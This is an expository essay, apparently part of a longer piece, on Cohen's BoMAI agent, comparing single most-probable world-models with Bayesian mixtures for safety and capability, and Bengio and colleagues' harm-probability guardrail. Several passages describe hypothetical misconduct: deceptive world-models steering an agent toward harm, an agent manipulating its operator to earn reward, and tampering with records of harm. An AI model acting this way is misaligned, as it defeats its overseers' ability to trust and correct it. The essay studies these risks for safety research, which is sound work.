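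### Why a finite number of deceptions is no protection

Christiano also made a reassuring argument. Whenever the MAP world-model's predictions about the agent's actual behaviour differ from the truth, it loses posterior probability on average, so it can mislead the agent in this way only finitely many times. He thought this made BoMAI's machinery for ruling out bad world-models unnecessary for the theorem. Cohen replied that he had wanted a proof of eventual safety that did not rely on the agent trying dangerous things and learning from the results.

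The argument gives no protection at any particular time. If a thousand misleading hypotheses ranked above the truth, each could become the MAP estimate in turn, and simulated reasoners would choose carefully when to mislead. Wei Dai remarked that if one bad episode could lead to disaster, a bound on the number of episodes might be only of academic interest. Christiano himself noted that the theorem assumes people can run enough episodes without anything bad happening in the meantime.

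Cohen considered letting the mentor control the first E episodes, so that the agent would start to act only once its world-model was safe. A large enough E removes one source of danger, because the world-models that his prior penalises will no longer be the most probable by the time the agent acts. It doesn't prevent errors about the agent's own policy, because the data that would correct them come only from episodes in which the agent follows that policy. For these errors, a longer mentored period just postpones the risk. Cohen took some comfort in the fact that the agent, like a self-driving car, would then be dangerous only if it were confused. He could not think of a plausible world-model that would be both dangerous and the most probable at that stage, but he gave this little weight, since it had taken him months to notice the problem of the altered memory.

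In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues still offer only informal reasons to expect safety before the limit. They expect the agent to learn during the mentor's episodes that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This gives some reason to think the agent will not acquire ambitions of its own. It gives less reason to think the agent is safe from simulated reasoners, who could correctly predict the end of the reward and still steer the agent towards a harmful message.

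### A world-model that need never be caught

A world-model can also be deceptive without making any false prediction that the agent could check. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a world-model that correctly predicts the reward for every action the mentor might take. For all other actions it can predict any reward, such as zero, as long as the action with the highest predicted reward actually earns that reward.

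Suppose the mentor's best action earns 0.6, and he never takes actions C and D, which earn 0.7 and 0.9. Shah's world-model correctly predicts the reward for C but predicts zero for D. The agent therefore chooses C, receives 0.7 as predicted, and never learns about D. The data fit this world-model exactly as well as the true one, so if it starts with more prior weight, it keeps more posterior weight forever. The reward theorem holds throughout because the agent outperforms the mentor. Shah thought it was not implausible that such a world-model would be MAP forever.

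A mixture is vulnerable to the same trick, and more so in this example. If the truth and Shah's world-model are the only two hypotheses, the MAP agent prefers D once the truth has a posterior above 50%, while an agent using the mixture prefers D only once that posterior is above 0.7/0.9, or about 78%.

Cohen replied that Shah had described a whole family of world-models, one for each way of deciding which action to favour. If a world-model picks the action for its effects outside the room, it has to simulate those effects, and under an assumption in the 2019 paper, the extra computation would eventually make it lose first place. If it picks the action on some other basis, it doesn't steer the agent towards harm outside the room. It also gains nothing by skipping the simulation of actions like D, because the penalty counted only the computation for actions the agent actually takes. Shah at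 first objected that his world-model had aims of its own, while Cohen's argument dealt with world-models that give the agent bad incentives, but he then accepted Cohen's answer.

That answer relied on an assumption that Cohen declared obsolete in February 2020, after he switched to the memory penalty. Between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, a machine could conceivably compute which action to favour, then carry only the result into the next episode. This would not obviously need more memory than the true hypothesis does.

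The replacement assumption, that world-models with outside ambitions need more memory, has some weak empirical support. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the agents that scored above the median and found the smallest neural network among them, measuring size by the widest layer. That layer had between 8 and 24 units for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 state variables. They do not claim that this is conclusive. The evidence compares different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. They name that comparison as the next thing to test.

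### Consulting every plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that keeps several hypotheses and rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The paper illustrates the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' forecasts, the correct member may be outvoted. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability can't exceed that estimate.

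Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to use. The simplest rule that Bengio and colleagues study picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm, and uses that theory's estimate. They prove that when the data are independent draws from one distribution, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, because the true theory eventually has the highest posterior and another theory can only have a higher product by predicting more harm. But once the true theory has the highest posterior, MAP's own estimate is exactly right. The rule's advantage over MAP is therefore its extra caution before that point, when the theorem does not yet apply.

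Their result for data of any kind is more useful, because it holds from the first step. It starts from a bound on how far the posterior of the truth can fall. On average, 1 divided by that posterior never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a stock has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold, because otherwise anyone could expect to profit by buying it and waiting. The same reasoning shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never drops below δ times its prior weight. For a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that floor is 0.0005.

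The guardrail then consults every theory that might be the truth. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps the n-th one if

posterior of the n-th ≥ α · (sum of the posteriors of the first n)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, only the MAP theory remains, and a smaller α admits more. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth is in the set at every step, and the highest estimate of harm in the set is never too low. Bengio and colleagues adapted this from a theorem that Cohen and others published in 2022.

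The rules can disagree widely. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give an action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.9:

| Rule | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| MAP | 0.001 |
| Mixture | 0.011 |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the set, α = 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Highest product of posterior and harm | 0.9 |

A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action under the first three rules and reject it under the last two. If the third theory is correct, the action allowed under the first three rules is 90% likely to do harm. Overconfidence is a safety problem even when the leading theory is very probable, because MAP ignores the theories that hold the remaining 10% of the probability and the mixture dilutes their predictions by averaging.

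A misleading hypothesis cannot get a harmful action past such a guardrail by predicting that the action is safe, because the true hypothesis is also in the set and predicts harm. In the first row of the earlier table, α = 0.05 keeps all nineteen hypotheses, and any one of the eighteen sound ones can block the action that is best under the leader. A misleading hypothesis can, however, block harmless actions. It could even block every action except one, much as Shah's world-model does with its zeros, but the agent could take that action only if the true hypothesis also predicted harm below the threshold.

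The method also addresses a version of BoMAI's memory problem. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that defines harm by what actually happened and another that defines it by what the computer recorded. While the recording works, no data can distinguish the theories, so their posterior ratio stays equal to their prior ratio. If the recording fails, the wrong theory fits the data better. A MAP agent depends entirely on the prior ranking the right theory first. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both theories until the first failure. If the right theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

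### What the guarantee costs

How small α has to be depends on the prior weight of the truth, which nobody knows. If that weight is one in a million and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.00000005. When the leading theory has a posterior of 0.1, the set can contain at most 230 theories with α = 0.01, but about 46 million with α = 0.00000005. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. Using the set therefore takes more computation than MAP saves.

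Without the set, the same floor under the posterior gives only a weak bound. The bound is the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, divided by δ times the prior weight of the truth. With the figures of 0.05 and 0.01, this division is the same as multiplying by 2,000. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts a 10% chance of harm then gives a bound of 2, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

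The experiment tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. If a single payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high expected payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average payouts, so there are 1,024 equally probable theories. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

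With α close to 1, the guardrail relied on little more than the MAP theory and rarely rejected anything, so the machine often exploded. Its estimate of the danger was usually too low for arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail using the full mixture, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The mixture's guardrail had no explosions when the threshold was low and many when it was high. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each carry a 93% risk of an explosion overall.

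To guarantee overestimating the risk 95% of the time with 1,024 equally weighted theories, α would have to be below 0.00005. With much larger values of α, the estimates were too high far more often than the theorem guarantees, though partly because they overestimated the risk of fairly safe arms. None of the 1,024 theories was designed to mislead, so the experiment measures the harm from ordinary uncertainty and doesn't test the case that worried Wei Dai.

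A guardrail may remain too cautious even with more data. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. If the guardrail forbids those actions, no observation will ever refute the theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who shows that an action is safe by taking it, an idea from a 2020 paper by Cohen and Hutter.

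A practical guardrail would also have to estimate the posteriors with a trained neural network, whose errors the theorems do not cover. The agent proposing actions might learn to find ones whose risk the network underestimates.

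## Whether MAP is good enough for superhuman performance

Cohen's claim that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman depends on three premises:

1. BoMAI's predictions approach Bayes-optimal ones.
2. A Bayes-optimal reasoner would learn far more from the observations people routinely make than people do.
3. BoMAI comes close enough to such a reasoner, early enough in its lifetime, to benefit.

Cohen and colleagues proved a version of the first premise, assuming that the true environment is in the model class. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, but an agent that only ever matched its mentor would satisfy this theorem. The word "vastly" depends on the other two premises, for which Cohen gave only informal reasons.

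### Beating people is easier than matching Bayes

An agent can fall well short of Bayes-optimal reward and still outperform every human. Suppose the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and m, a Bayes-optimal agent would expect to earn B, and a human expert would expect to earn H. Planning with a MAP world-model whose posterior is p loses at most (1 − p) · m compared with Bayes-optimal planning. The MAP agent therefore beats the expert whenever

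(1 − p) · m < B − H

With m = 100, B = 90 and H = 50, any p above 0.6 is enough. If the Bayes-optimal agent would earn only 55, p has to exceed 0.95. These expectations are averages over the agent's own posterior, so their accuracy depends on its prior. If Cohen is right that people waste most of what they observe, B − H is large, and the agent can lose a lot by using MAP and still outperform people.

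In a class as large as BoMAI's, p can stay tiny for a long time, and then the inequality guarantees nothing. The agent may still do well if similar actions are best under the leading hypotheses, but it does badly if a worthwhile attempt looks pointless under its most probable hypothesis.

A version of BoMAI that Cohen suggested in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* can illustrate this. A machine replaces the human operator, reads the agent's text as an amino acid sequence, makes the protein, and rewards the agent based on how the protein behaves. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate proteins, and the agent's posterior gives each one an independent 1% chance of working. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it proposes each working protein, 0 for proposing one that fails, and 0.001 for proposing nothing.

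The agent expects about ten of the proteins to work. But the most probable single hypothesis is that none does, even though its probability is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Any hypothesis in which one particular protein works and the rest fail is 99 times less probable. The MAP agent therefore proposes nothing and earns 0.1 over 100 steps. A person with the same beliefs would try a new protein at every step and expect to earn 1. Cohen and colleagues' example of superhuman performance is cancer research, where most new ideas probably fail too.

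The agent escapes this trap if its MAP world-model treats the outcomes as random, with a 1% success rate, because it then assigns the same value to trying as the person does. Suppose the mentor proposes some proteins, the first 50 fail, and the 51st works. This refutes "none works". The hypothesis "only number 51 works" needs about 10 extra bits to specify the protein. The random world-model gives the observed results a probability of 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.01, a penalty of 7.4 bits. If the two descriptions are otherwise equally long, the random world-model becomes the MAP hypothesis, and the agent starts to try new proteins by itself. Before the first success, "none works" was more probable than the random world-model. BoMAI would probably get past this stage, because it computes expected information gain from the full posterior, which would lead it to call on the mentor. The mentor would still have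 to be someone who tries proteins.

### How much there is to learn from ordinary observations

Some mathematical results support the idea that a perfect reasoner would learn quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates the bound on the mixture's total squared error for AIXI's model class. The bound is K · ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of a computable environment.

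If K were 10,000, the total would be at most about 6,900, so the mixture's forecast for what it observes would be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 690,000 steps on average. If each step supplied one character of text, that would be roughly the length of a long novel, which an operator typing 200 characters a minute for eight hours a day would enter in about a week.

Nobody knows K for a real room with a real operator, and K could be enormous. The bound also covers only what the agent observes after its own actions, so it doesn't show that the agent could work out which untried treatment would cure a disease.

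The comparison with people also assumes equal observations. A human expert starts with decades of experience and knowledge from books, while BoMAI starts with a very general prior and receives only the observations the operator enters. Until BoMAI has enough relevant data, a person may do better despite reasoning less well. Cohen and colleagues allow for this in their cancer example by assuming that the operator supplies enough data.

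Whether an agent counts as superhuman also depends on the reward. BoMAI's rewards cannot exceed 1 per step, so if the mentor already averages 0.95, no agent can earn vastly more. Even a much higher reward may not mean better work. Christiano considered this the main problem with BoMAI's competitiveness, because the operator rewards "answers that look good to a human", which may not be good answers. People who relied on such answers would fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to earn the reward.

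Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with most tasks, and he thought people could keep adjusting the setup, for example by having a second person watch the operator. He also thought operators would improve with experience. A cancer researcher could ask for a proposal, test it outside the room, and come back better able to judge the next one. In an earlier design, he had tried to reward truth more directly. The operator would read BoMAI's answer and then make a prediction about a randomly chosen question, and BoMAI's reward would depend on how accurate the prediction was. Cohen said he did not have much confidence in this design.

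### Rough models in the early period

Superhuman performance in the limit is of little use if the agent takes millions of years to approach it. Cohen answered that the 2019 prior penalizes slow world-models, so BoMAI would start with fast, rough ones. He expected these to be enough because people also get by with rough models of one another.

Wei Dai worried that the operator might never type enough messages for the true world-model to overtake less accurate ones. Simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer appears to take exponential time, so the true model would have a very small prior weight. Even on Christiano's figures for the same prior, which assume that the simulation takes much less computation, a faithful simulation starts about 1.4 trillion bits behind a rougher model. If it predicted each episode 100 bits better, it would need about 14 billion episodes to catch up. At one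 episode a minute, that is about 27,000 years.

Cohen accepted that the delay could be very long, but said this did not affect the theorems. If the true model is very slow, he said, the designers could safely penalise slowness less, which would bring in useful models sooner. He thought this would at best cancel out the difficulty. Wei Dai replied that the designers would have to know how much they could safely reduce the penalty. If it were too strong, the MAP world-model would output little more than random bits and the agent would be useless, but if it were too weak, the agent might become dangerous before it became useful. Trial and error would not be a safe way to find the range in between.

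Cohen then proposed a schedule in which the designers would start with a strong penalty and wait until the agent had seen enough data for human-level performance. They would then exclude all world-models that use fewer than s steps per episode, and multiply s by a constant α after each episode until the agent reached human level. Doubling s each time would take it from 1 to Christiano's figure of 10¹⁵ steps in 50 episodes, and raising it by 10% each time would take about 360. The schedule is safe only if harmful world-models are slower than their harmless counterparts by at least some constant factor, which Cohen assumed but did not prove.

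It is also uncertain whether rough models would be good enough. Under Bayes' rule, a world-model gains probability by predicting anything the agent observes, including details that don't matter for its decisions. Suppose each episode contains 1,000 bits of the operator's text and one reward, which is either 0 or 1. A rough model that predicts the text 2% better gains 20 bits per episode. A model that predicts the reward perfectly gains at most about one bit if both rewards were equally likely. If no model can do both, the first ends up with the higher posterior probability, although the second would be more useful for planning. A mixture would also give the first model nearly all the weight. People's rough models of one another are different, in that someone can often tell whether a colleague will like a proposal without being able to predict her sentences.

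Cohen's account of the early period doesn't apply directly to the published agent. The 2020 prior penalises memory instead of time, so a compact but extremely slow world-model no longer needs extra evidence to overcome a penalty for slowness. That may help the agent predict accurately sooner, but it removes the reason to expect its early world-models to take little compute to run.

### The best model that k steps can buy

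Cohen's "shady" argument for early competence was that his theorems should still hold if the best world-model limited to k computation steps replaced the truth. He added that if this argument failed and the penalty on slow models was set safely, BoMAI would be useless but not dangerous.

For a mixture, Veness and colleagues prove something close to what he wanted. Their bound doesn't require the truth to be in the class. If P is the true distribution, then for every hypothesis Q in the class, the mixture's total squared error over n steps is at most

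ln(1/w(Q)) + D(P ‖ Q)

where w(Q) is the prior weight of Q and D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence over those n steps. Suppose the best k-step model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and loses 0.01 nats per step compared with the truth. After 100,000 steps the mixture's total squared error is at most 69 + 1,000, an average of 0.0107 per step. Nearly all of that comes from the limits of the best available model, and hardly any from the mixture's initial uncertainty about which model is best.

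MAP has no such guarantee. In the earlier example where hypothesis i predicts i − 1 ones followed by zeros, the truth (ones forever) is missing from the class, but hypothesis 1,001 matches it for the first 1,000 symbols. The bound therefore limits the mixture's total squared error over those symbols to 13.8, while MAP predicts all 1,000 of them incorrectly.

Cohen's argument fails for MAP because the data come from the real world, not from the best k-step model. The convergence proof relies on the data coming from the true source, in which case the ratio of a rival's probability to the truth's cannot rise on average. The ratio of a rival's probability to that of the best k-step model can rise on average, so new rivals may keep becoming the most probable model. Some restricted classes may avoid this problem, but that would need a separate proof. Even the mixture's bound covers only forecasts,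 and Grünwald and Langford's classifiers show that forecasts that are good by this measure can still lead to many wrong decisions.

### A million evaluations or a million people

Christiano doubted Cohen's claim that BoMAI would be more useful per unit of computation than simulated humans. He argued that if BoMAI compares a million action sequences, a million simulated people could match it by dividing up the same search, and he expected them to find a smarter approach. His count leaves out the agent's possible observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each of 20 steps, exact planning has to consider about a trillion possible futures.

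Cohen thought that a practical version of BoMAI, which would sample instead of searching exhaustively, could become very competitive, since BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with a strange prior. He also said he had an idea for finding a MAP world-model with less computation, which he sent to Christiano privately. He thought the idea had a low chance of being hugely important, but more than 1%.

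Christiano had some sympathy with this but wanted the practical planner modelled explicitly. He also objected to combining the agent's best features from different stages. He argued that if the agent becomes safe only in the limit, its competitiveness should be judged there too, where it may be running extremely slow world-models. Cohen agreed in principle but did not think safety depended on the agent becoming uncompetitive.

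The exponential search is a problem for any exact planner, including a mixture agent. MAP reduces the computation needed to simulate each future, but BoMAI first has to find the most probable world-model in an infinite class. Finding it may require an enormous amount of computation, even if the model itself runs fast.

### When the exact mixture is cheap

For some model classes, MAP saves very little computation. Veness and colleagues built an agent that approximates AIXI and plans with an exact mixture over a huge class of models. They adapted its prediction algorithm from context tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995.

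Each hypothesis in this class is a tree that uses the most recent bits to set the probability that the next bit is a 1. For example, one tree might give a 10% chance of a 1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the chance might be 30% or 50%, depending on the bit before that. There are about 210 billion trees that use at most the last six bits, and the number roughly squares with each additional bit, so adding up their forecasts one by one is infeasible.

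The algorithm instead stores one large tree with a node for every possible recent context. Each node keeps count of the zeros and ones that have followed its context. From these counts it calculates KT, the probability that a single coin of unknown bias would have given to those bits. It then combines the nodes from the bottom up:

W(node) = ½ · KT(node) + ½ · W(left child) · W(right child)

The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that extend one bit further back. At the deepest level, W is just KT. At the top, W is exactly the Bayes mixture over all the trees, with larger trees getting less prior weight. A new bit changes the counts along only one path, so with six bits of context, seven nodes need updating.

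Replacing the sum by a maximum gives the MAP version, known as context tree maximising:

M(node) = the larger of ½ · KT(node) and ½ · M(left child) · M(right child)

This finds the tree with the highest posterior and also updates one path per bit. Both calculations are easy because, in this class, choices in the left and right branches are independent.

For example, suppose each tree uses at most one previous bit as context, the starting context is 0, and the next six bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree with a single coin assigns these bits a probability of 0.0049. The tree with one coin for each context assigns them 0.3125 × 0.3125, or 0.098, so its posterior is 20/21. This is the MAP tree, and it gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is 1, compared with 0.857 for the mixture of both trees. Both methods average over the unknown biases of the coins, and MAP fixes only the shape of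 the tree.

Using a single tree also reduces the computation needed for planning only slightly. To simulate a future, the mixture agent updates the nodes along one path for each simulated bit and undoes the changes afterwards. With a single fixed tree, it would only read down a path. Both take time proportional to the depth of the tree, regardless of the length of the agent's history. In the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues, by contrast, planning with one hypothesis reduced the computation by a factor of 100.

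### What the approximate AIXI achieved

Veness and colleagues planned with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of sampling method that Cohen later suggested for BoMAI. The search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look best, while occasionally trying the others. The agent was tested on eight small problems without knowing the rules at the start, and it got close to optimal performance on all of them. It did at least as well as the two other learning agents it was compared with.

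| Problem | Interaction cycles needed | Planning time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

In the Tiger problem, the agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger with a payoff of −100. It can listen for a fee of 1, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening a door has an expected payoff of −6.5 after one report and about 6.7 after two matching reports, so a good agent listens first. Planning more than one step ahead mattered most in a version where the agent could listen only while sitting and open a door only after standing up. In that version, the tree search earned 3.97 per cycle, while a simpler planner with the same predictions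 and number of simulations earned −0.97.

They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and whatever was in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

A person would probably need far fewer than five million rounds to learn a three-card game. Someone who saw only the raw bits might also struggle, but Veness and colleagues did not test this. Still, exact averaging over a huge model class did not make the agent superhuman. They list the restricted model class as one of the agent's main limitations and say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

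The experiments also give little evidence of how much worse MAP would have done. Veness and colleagues mention an earlier agent, BLHT, that predicts with the single most probable tree, and they state that their mixture has "a much stronger convergence result", but they did not compare the two agents experimentally. Their agent also looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead and chose most of its early actions at random, because fully Bayesian exploration required too much computation. It therefore made little use of the mixture's advantage in valuing information.

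### Systems trained to one set of weights

MAP saves the most computation when a search can find one good hypothesis but summing over the whole hypothesis class is infeasible. Neural networks are the main example. Trained networks already outperform the best people at some tasks, and each runs on a single set of weights.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) used one network and a tree search, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But its search used the exact rules of Go, so it never had to choose a world-model. MuZero (2019) is more like a MAP agent. It learned its own model of the game, planned with that one model, and matched its predecessors' superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. Its training penalized large weights, so the result resembles a MAP estimate. MuZero shows that an agent can plan with a single learned model and beat every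 human, which is good evidence that the loss from using one model can be harmless.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero do not show that a MAP agent learns more than people from the same observations. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games against itself, while a person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. With that much data, choosing one hypothesis instead of averaging over many may hardly matter. The programs could also lose any number of training games without lasting damage, and their training added randomness to their moves, so they kept testing moves they would otherwise have ignored. Without such exploration, an agent that planned with its MAP world-model could keep a false belief about an action it never tried.

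Large language models are weaker evidence that planning with one hypothesis is good enough, even when they outperform experts. Their weights are a point estimate, but a network with fixed weights can still behave like a mixture of many hypotheses about its input, as Grau-Moya and colleagues' largest Transformer did. If a language model with one set of weights solves an expert's problem by weighing several explanations at once, its success doesn't show that it could have done so with a single world-model.
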